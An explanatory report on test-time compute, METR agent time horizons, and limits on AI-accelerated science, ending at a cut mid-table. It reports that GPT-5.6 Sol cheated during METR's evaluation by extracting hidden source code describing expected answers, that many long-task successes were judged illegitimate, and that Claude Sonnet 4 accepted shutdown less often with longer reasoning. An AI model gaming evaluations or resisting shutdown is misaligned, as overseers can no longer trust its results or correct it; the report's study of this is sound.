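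A model also has to use the extra steps well, and developers train this skill by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If checking a result or trying another approach leads to more correct answers, the model does so more often, even if nobody has shown it how. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason at length this way. Muennighoff and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, which took only 26 minutes. Their model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so the 1,000 examples may mostly have taught it to use what it had learned.

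### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each independent attempt has a chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^k .$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of 50 independent attempts will be correct 92% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

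The average success rate on a first attempt does not determine how coverage grows. One model might have a 5% chance on every problem, while another has a 10% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest:

| Attempts per problem | 5% chance on every problem | 10% on half, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

Both models score 5% with one attempt, but repetition can never take the uneven one past 50%.

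Real models are very uneven. Brown and colleagues gave Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of programming contests. Its coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. If it had had a 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them, so nearly all of its chances must have lain in a few problems. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. (A chance of one in a million would usually look like zero in this test, so the true ceiling may be slightly higher.)

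### Recognising a right answer

Fifty attempts that each have a 5% chance of being right will produce about two or three right answers, which are useful only if there is a way to pick them out from the 47 or 48 wrong ones.

A vote can do this when the mistakes vary. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are right and no single wrong answer appears in more than 5% of them. The right answer will then win almost any large vote, although most attempts are wrong. If instead 50% of the attempts share one mistake, a single attempt is still right 30% of the time, but a vote among 101 attempts is right only about 1% of the time, and adding more attempts makes the vote pick the wrong answer even more consistently.

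Brown and colleagues measured the gap between finding answers and recognising them on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tested choosing one final answer by voting or with a scoring model. With these methods, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

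Some of that gap may be illusory, because coverage counts lucky guesses. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), another common test for models, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 10,000 times per question would find the right answer to more than 99.99% of the questions. Guessing may also help explain how the tiny model Pythia-160M reached 57% coverage on MATH, though it solved only 0.27% with one attempt.

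A proof checker or a good set of software tests is much harder to satisfy by luck. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of a set of real faults in software projects with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt. However, the same tests selected and graded the repairs, so a programmer without those tests could not expect the whole gain.

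Even a fairly reliable checker can fail on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 84% of the accepted answers are right. That share falls to 9% if the chance is 0.1%, and making more attempts doesn't raise it. A model that scores answers can do worse, because picking the highest score out of thousands favours answers it overrates.

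### Curves for search, revision and longer chains

Snell and colleagues compared these methods on 500 problems from MATH, with budgets of up to 256 attempts per problem. They divided the problems into five levels of difficulty according to how often their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, solved them. At small budgets, search clearly beat independent attempts, but the advantage shrank as the budget grew and often reversed. On easy problems, more search lowered accuracy because it exploited flaws in the scoring model, in some cases by adding repetitive, uninformative steps. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no method made much progress.

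Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty almost matched the accuracy of 64 independent attempts using only 16. This comparison excludes the computation used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

They also trained the model to revise its own answers. When it revised an answer that was already right, the next version was wrong about 38% of the time, so they chose among all the versions, using a vote or a scoring model, instead of keeping the last one. A series of revisions then did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts. Easy problems benefited most from revision alone, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and independent attempts, probably because revision tends to improve one approach and independent attempts can try several.

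Extra thinking could also replace some training. On easy and medium problems, the model with extra test-time compute could outperform a model about 14 times as large that answered once. On the hardest problems, spending the computation on a larger model was better. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH problems. The small model succeeded partly because a separate model scored its steps.

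In the s1 experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened a single chain of thought by blocking the model's attempts to end its reasoning. Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 50% without intervention to 57% at an average of 7,320 thinking tokens, a gain of two problems, from 15 to 17. It levelled off after six blocks, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops. On two larger tests, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points for science questions and 0.4 for MATH.

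Muennighoff and colleagues also took votes among up to 64 answers from the model they built s1 from, and the voted answers did not match s1's performance. They concluded that serial reasoning uses computation better than parallel attempts. But s1 also had extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of serial steps.

No method seems to be best in every case. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models, which generated more than 30 billion tokens. The best method depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the computing budget. When the best method was used at each budget, accuracy kept rising as the budget grew.

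### Effort settings on models from 2026

Most AI companies now let users set how much test-time compute a model uses. Higher effort produces a longer chain of thought, so the user pays for more tokens and waits longer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, quotes DeepSeek's figures for its model V4.1-Flash. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, which removed a little more than a quarter of the errors. It also used about 2.5 times as many tokens. On AIME problems from 2026, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

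*GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking in each task, treats every effort setting of a model as a separate examinee. It places them all on an ability scale like the $\theta$ in the statistical model of people's test answers. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 on this scale from low to high effort, and GPT 5.4 gained 0.62. On the simplest version of such a scale, a gain of 0.92 raises a 50% chance of success to 72%, and a 10% chance to 22%. The gains are comparable to the difference between two leading models, so a ranking can depend on which effort settings the testers choose.

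The benefit also depended on the task. Going from low to medium effort added 0.42 on average for spatial and intuitive tasks, 0.37 for quantitative reasoning and 0.31 for logical reasoning. Tasks that mainly required models to respect constraints gained only 0.17.

Newer models also need less written reasoning than older ones for the same problems. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions for which an older model, o3-mini, wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. People take around three minutes on such questions, but this estimate is very uncertain, ranging from less than one minute to more than an hour. One reason is that some tasks that take people a long time happen to suit language models. Training can therefore replace thinking in language models, much as it did in Hex.

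### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models perform worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest, they told the model "you have an apple and an orange" and asked how many fruits that makes. They inserted irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code between that sentence and the question, but the correct answer was always 2.

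When the distractions were statements about probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned more. When the distractions were code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and with code it improved as it reasoned for longer. But when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, o3 tended to apply the puzzle's complicated solution. Adding distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise and raised o3's accuracy.

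Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which were weaker predictors. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues used two designs. In the first, they asked for more or less reasoning and compared the results. In the second, they let the model answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. Only the first avoids the selection problem, since a bad start can make an answer both long and wrong. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues suggested the same explanation when they found that longer answers were less accurate on average. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit question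 with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% in the second design but did not fall this way in the first. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both, so extra reasoning probably did cause its decline.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) also controlled how much the model reasoned. Some of its questions had no determinate answer, and the correct response was to recognise this. Accuracy on these questions was 77.1% when the model answered directly and fell with every increase in assigned reasoning, to 62.1% at the longest setting. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed between about 82% and 84%. A model told to keep reasoning seems more likely to give a definite answer to a question that doesn't have one.

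### How much reasoning comes too late

A different approach is to cut a chain of thought at many points and see what the model would have answered at each. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* with six open models on mathematics, science and programming, cutting each chain about every 256 tokens and sampling 16 answers from each point. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy first reached its maximum, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that maximum.

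A larger share of useless reasoning did not mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the best point, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after that point, and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

The best stopping point is known only in hindsight, and picking the highest of many noisy measurements overstates its accuracy. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 30 stopping points, so further reasoning neither helps nor hurts. With 16 answers at each point, the best point will have about 12 right answers on average, or 75%. The end of the chain would seem 25 points worse purely by chance. The bias is much smaller on questions that a model almost always gets right or wrong, but the true loss is probably still less than 9 points.

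Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used a similar method, mostly on small models that answer questions about images. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Stopping there also requires the answer key, and a lucky early guess counts as a solution. On a question with four options, ten independent guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most in multiple-choice questions, but models lost a correct answer in 11% of those, compared with 24% of free-answer questions. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways.

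Shortening the reasoning did not improve accuracy. The early-stopping methods tested removed up to half of the useless reasoning, but the models still lost correct answers about as often.

### Why extra reasoning can do harm

One explanation is that errors accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has found the solution after $n$ steps with probability $1 - e^{-n/20}$. Each step also has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects. Its chance of ending with the right answer is then

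$$P(n) = \left(1 - e^{-n/20}\right) \times 0.995^n .$$

| Steps | Has found the solution | Has made no lasting error | Ends with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 95% | 37% |
| 48 | 91% | 79% | 71% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 37% | 37% |

The best length is 48 steps, and a model that continues to 200 does no better than one that stops at 10. A model that finds solutions twice as fast should stop after about 30 steps. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding, described in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), that the best length was shorter for more capable models. But a model that makes half as many lasting errors should continue to about 61 steps, so the best length is not always shorter for a better model.

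*The Deterministic Horizon* offers a rival explanation, that the errors come from the limited capacity of attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text) rather than from the difficulty of the individual steps. Gema and colleagues' examples suggest a third cause, that a model with room for more tokens tries to use every detail in the question, including the irrelevant ones. In the longest answers to their logic puzzles, models often tested every possible arrangement and doubted correct deductions.

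The evidence on the newest models is mixed and mostly indirect. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Guan and colleagues' six models were small or relatively old. For large models from 2026, average scores generally rise with effort, as in *GIM* and in Tang and colleagues' tests with the clock stopped. But scores on particular questions can fall even as the average rises. Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, even for the models that failed to count two fruits.

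### Tokens and seconds

A faster chip does not change these curves if the horizontal axis shows tokens. An 11,400-token answer takes 114 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 11.4 seconds at 1,000, but it is just as likely to be right at either speed.

Under a time limit, however, a faster chip can raise accuracy by letting a model produce more reasoning tokens, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. At 100 tokens per second, DeepSeek's model can produce about 4,600 tokens in 46 seconds, its average for an AIME problem at the lower effort setting. A chip 2.5 times as fast allows it to reason at the higher setting in the same time.

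Seconds are also a poor measure of how hard a model is working. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, compare models with people, whose response times carry information about effort and fluency. The delay before a model's answer depends largely on the hardware, on how many requests the server handles together, and on the network. None of these has much to do with the model's ability. The number of tokens or operations it uses may be more informative, because some models can decide how much to think. Jo and Wilson propose describing this by

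$$\log T_{ij} = \tau_i + \phi_i \zeta_j + \beta^{\top} Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the time or computation that model $j$ spends on question $i$. The question's general demand for effort is $\tau_i$, and $\zeta_j$ is the model's tendency to think at length, which affects some questions more than others, as $\phi_i$ allows. $Z_{ij}$ stands for hardware, server load and similar influences, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for random variation. The equation is only a proposal, since their experiments concern how the wording of questions affects scores.

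The corresponding equation for people has a term for each person's speed. In the equation for language models, that term is closer to a habit, and a high value could mean that a model is thorough or that it wastes tokens.

Tokens are an imperfect unit too, because a token from a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly nine times as much computation as one from a model with 8 billion. When Brown and colleagues gave two Llama models of these sizes the same total computation, the smaller one achieved higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one was almost always better on programming contests. Token counts are also a poor measure of elapsed time when attempts run in parallel. A hundred attempts use about a hundred times as many tokens as one but, with enough processors, take only as long as the slowest.

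### Tasks without an answer key

Almost all of these curves come from mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, because researchers can grade thousands of answers to them with little effort. For an essay, a business plan or a new scientific theory, researchers often use another language model as the judge. Hariri and colleagues note that such judges can favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first. Extra computation that makes an answer longer may therefore raise its score without improving its quality.

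The lack of an answer key affects the methods as well as the grading. Without a checker, a program has to choose among its attempts by voting or with a scoring model. In Brown and colleagues' test, these methods chose correctly on about 41% of problems, although the right answer was among the attempts for 98%. Voting is also hard with essays, because no two are the same. Reinforcement learning has mostly taught models to think at length about problems with answers that a program can check, so they may use the time less well on other problems. *Exstill* cites a study in which models trained to reason about general problems became worse at financial ones.

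Extra reasoning sometimes changes a model's answer when there is no agreed way to judge whether the new answer is better. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer accepting shutdown 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. Its longer answers often included doubts about whether the preference they expressed was real.

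Snell and colleagues chose mathematics partly because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing conclusions from it. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how much extra compute would help with questions that depend on a measurement nobody has made.

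## AI agents that work for hours and days

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor. The model acts, a program returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit. A run can last for hours or days. The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit research institute that evaluates AI models. METR reports this measure in minutes and hours, which are easy to mistake for the time an agent can spend working.

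### What a time horizon measures

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A model with a five-hour horizon may therefore take much less than five hours to finish a task that takes an expert five hours.

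In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A set of a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

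A model can have a long horizon even without written thinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on questions it had to answer without a chain of thought, and roughly estimated its 50% horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The question set was different from METR's, and Astra could answer nearly all of the questions, which makes the estimate less certain.

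METR's graphs show how an agent's success rate changes with the length of the task. They are not performance curves, which show how success on the same tasks changes with thinking time. Growth in time horizons from one model to the next also doesn't show what more time would do for either model. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes that growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which are improvements in the quality of thinking.

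### How METR estimates the horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid experts to do the task and used the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. The data for long tasks are weaker because, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people were timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

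Each agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the curve that METR fits to these results, which is equivalent to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%, which is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $h = 12$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$, it is about 71 minutes.

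METR last updated its public chart on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source with figures taken from METR's data file in October, gives that model a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five tasks in the suite take people that long, and none takes more than 30 hours.

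In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

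### A constant chance of failure

An agent that can do an eight-hour task might be expected to do a sixteen-hour one by working through two eight-hour halves. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation of why it often fails. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right. In general, if the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, then

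$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This formula roughly fit METR's early data, which Ord took as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

The formula predicts a model's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon, $h$. Success is 80% when $2^{-t/h} = 0.8$, which gives $t = h \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32h$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

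Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's formula much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. For 27-minute tasks, the formula gives a success rate of 94% instead of 80%. For tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon, it gives 25%, while a curve through METR's two figures gives 40%. Taken at face value, Opus 4.5 failed too often on short tasks and too rarely on long ones for a single constant failure rate.

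The 27 minutes is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR read the 80% and 50% horizons off the same fitted curve, and an agent's occasional failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole curve. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A mistake in METR's fitting method, which it corrected in March 2026, had also made 80% horizons generally too low. Errors in the human times make them too low as well. METR estimates that correcting for these errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

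With the larger suite and the corrected method, the gap for Opus 4.5 is much smaller. The table compares Ord's prediction with the figures that Metavert took from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | METR's 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
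| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

All six 80% horizons are shorter than predicted, but four of the predictions lie inside the intervals, a fifth is at the edge, and only the one for Opus 4.6 is clearly outside. The 50% horizons used for the predictions are uncertain too. The six results are also not independent, because every model attempted much the same tasks and METR fitted the same kind of curve to each. The assumption of a single failure rate for all tasks is probably wrong, but not by as much as the comparison of 93 with 27 minutes suggests.

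The choice of curve matters most for work that must be very reliable. From the original figures for Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's type of curve gives about seven seconds. METR thinks measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than its whole suite contains.

### Falling failure rates or a mixture of tasks

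One explanation for the pattern is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use to study how the risk of failure or death changes over time:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The Weibull curve fitted the data no better overall than METR's. Even so, Ord found the results persuasive and dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

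If the human figure is right, people have an advantage over agents on very long tasks even when both have the same 50% horizon. Ord noticed something similar in 2025. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4% at twelve hours. Ord gave the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than he thought. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. But the human data also mix people of different ability, and a group's average success rate can fall slowly even if every member fails at a constant rate.

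Mixing tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. An agent might face a mix in which half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Its failure rate stays constant during each task. Its average success rate would be 50% at about three hours and 80% at about 40 minutes, so the 80% horizon would be 0.22 of the 50% horizon. Most of the failures on short tasks come from the hard ones. On long tasks, the agent fails nearly all of the hard ones, but its successes on the easy ones keep the average up.

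METR's results show large differences in success rate between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted can show that failure rates fall during a task, however good the data. A mixture of tasks with constant or rising failure rates could have produced any such curve that seems to show a falling rate.

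Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate these explanations. If a task has a constant failure rate and half-life $h$, the chance that two independent attempts both succeed is

$$\left(2^{-t/h}\right)^2 = 2^{-2t/h},$$

which equals the chance of one success on a task twice as long. This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, so it is also true of their average, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent succeeds on both of two attempts at three-hour tasks 39% of the time, and on a single attempt at six-hour tasks 39% of the time. If the failure rate fell during a task, two successes would be equivalent to one success on a task more than twice as long. If it rose, the equivalent task would be less than twice as long.

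In METR's data the equivalent task was usually less than twice as long. Zhao's median estimate for leading models was about 1.4 times the length on the current suite and 1.3 times on the original one. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. On the original suite, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches. The evidence on the current suite is weaker. Three of the five models that allowed the same comparison showed such signs, and none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

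A rising rate could mean that mistakes made early in a task cause more mistakes later. It could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need, so that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard as a two-hour one from the start. Attempts that fail for a shared reason, such as a fault in the testing software, would produce the same pattern. Zhao notes that deciding between the first two explanations would require experiments with shorter and longer versions of the same task.

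### What keeps long runs from paying

Extra time helps only if an agent keeps making progress. To measure how much it helps, researchers have to give the same agent more time on the same tasks. Kimi K3 scored higher with a longer time limit in *AutoDataBench*, but the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* left much of their time unused.

Mistakes are the most obvious obstacle. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right on a ten-day project, and the project succeeds only if every day's work is right. A single run will succeed once in 1,024 times. If the agent learns only at the end whether the run succeeded, and starts over each time it fails, it will need about 10,000 days of work on average. If someone checks each day's work and the agent repeats only the days that failed, it will need an average of 20 days. A reliable check during the work can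 therefore be worth far more than additional time.

That calculation assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. GPT-5's results suggest this is often false, so on some tasks more attempts would help little unless the agent learned from its failures or changed its method.

An agent that learns from its failures has to remember them. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of the most a model can read at once. If the model wrote 100 tokens per second without a break, it would reach that limit in 43 minutes. In three days it would write about 26 million tokens, roughly a hundred times the limit. Real agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, but those programs also produce text that the model has to read. During a long run, the software therefore has to delete old text, summarise it, or let the model keep notes in files.

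Each of these methods can lose something the agent needs. A summary might record that a program now works but leave out the three repairs that failed, and the agent may then try one of them again. In METR's debugging example, each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. More time doesn't fix this, because it only produces more text to forget, but better notes or a better way to search them might help.

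Agents also often have no outside source of correction. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, unlike much real work. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when their output was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be hard for anyone else to use or maintain. If nobody points this out, nothing prompts the agent to spend its remaining hours fixing it.

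### Tools, tasks, attempts and cost

When two agents get different results from long runs, the cause may be the software around the model rather than thinking time. In January 2026, METR switched the software it uses to run its tests and compared five models on its older tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o's and o3's scores differed by a statistically significant amount, so part of the variation was chance. METR suspects that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the software or its prompts.

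A few tasks can also change a result a lot. METR's suite includes five from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems whose descriptions and solutions are public. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Without the public tasks in the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects noise from having so few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell.

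Scoring becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. An agent with a larger budget may have more time to find a flaw in the test, so cheating could account for part of a rise in scores.

Differences in the number of attempts and total computation can also hide the effect of time. One agent working for 72 hours uses about as much computation as 72 copies working in parallel for an hour each at the same pace. A fair test would compare the long run with the best result a checker could pick from the short ones. If the long run did better, the extra serial steps would have helped. Otherwise, the agent would have gained nothing from building on its earlier work, and the short runs would have finished 71 hours sooner.

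The length of a task is hard to define for projects that take people months. Most such projects involve working with other people, but METR's tasks include no continuing interaction with a human. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who gets normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project without any feedback. It concludes that its current tasks don't determine the right answer.

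## Whether faster thinking speeds up science and software

Most research combines thinking with waiting. Suppose a project needs 30 days of thought and 60 days of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think ten times faster, the thought takes three days and the project takes 63 days instead of 90. Even infinitely fast thought would leave the 60 days of waiting, so faster thinking can make the project at most 1.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives this limit for any process in which only one part speeds up.

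If the project needed 85 days of thought and only 5 of waiting, the same tenfold increase would cut it from 90 days to 13.5. The dispute over how much fast minds would speed up science is therefore largely about how long researchers have to wait for experiments and other outside processes, and whether faster thinkers could shorten that wait.

### The case that experiments set the pace

*Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, criticised the belief that a clever enough mind could solve any problem just by thinking about it. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Collecting them takes experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He added that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's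 would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly accepts that a computer could simulate a cell much faster than real time. But somebody would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which don't speed up. He expects AI to accelerate discovery, perhaps significantly. He rejects only the idea that great discoveries would follow within days of the first superhuman AI, so cutting a project from 90 days to 63 is compatible with his view.

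Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with much of this. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
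- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. If small errors grow tenfold every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only three weeks.
- Laws, habits and ethics restrict what people will allow, as with the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Yet Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His forecast combines intelligence, speed and number of copies, so it does not show how much speed alone would contribute.

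He bases it on the history of biology, where he thinks that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. This evidence is suggestive, but an idea can look obvious in hindsight, and researchers who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and more money.

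Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both mean at least a hundredfold acceleration, but the longer period leaves more time for steps that must happen one after another. If a treatment needs five rounds of experiments that each take a year, nobody can finish it in one year. In five years, however, a thousand treatments could go through all their rounds at the same time, given enough laboratories.

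### How fast thinkers could shorten the wait

*Think Twice*, a long reply to Kelly that a blog reposted in 2013, describes four ways to speed up experimentation: doing each experiment faster, using less material, running many at once, and choosing better experiments. It adds that fast minds could replace some experiments with simulations.

In the example project, suppose the 60 days of waiting consist of six experiments of ten days each. With thinking ten times faster, the total depends on what the researchers do about the experiments:

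| What the researchers do | Thought | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
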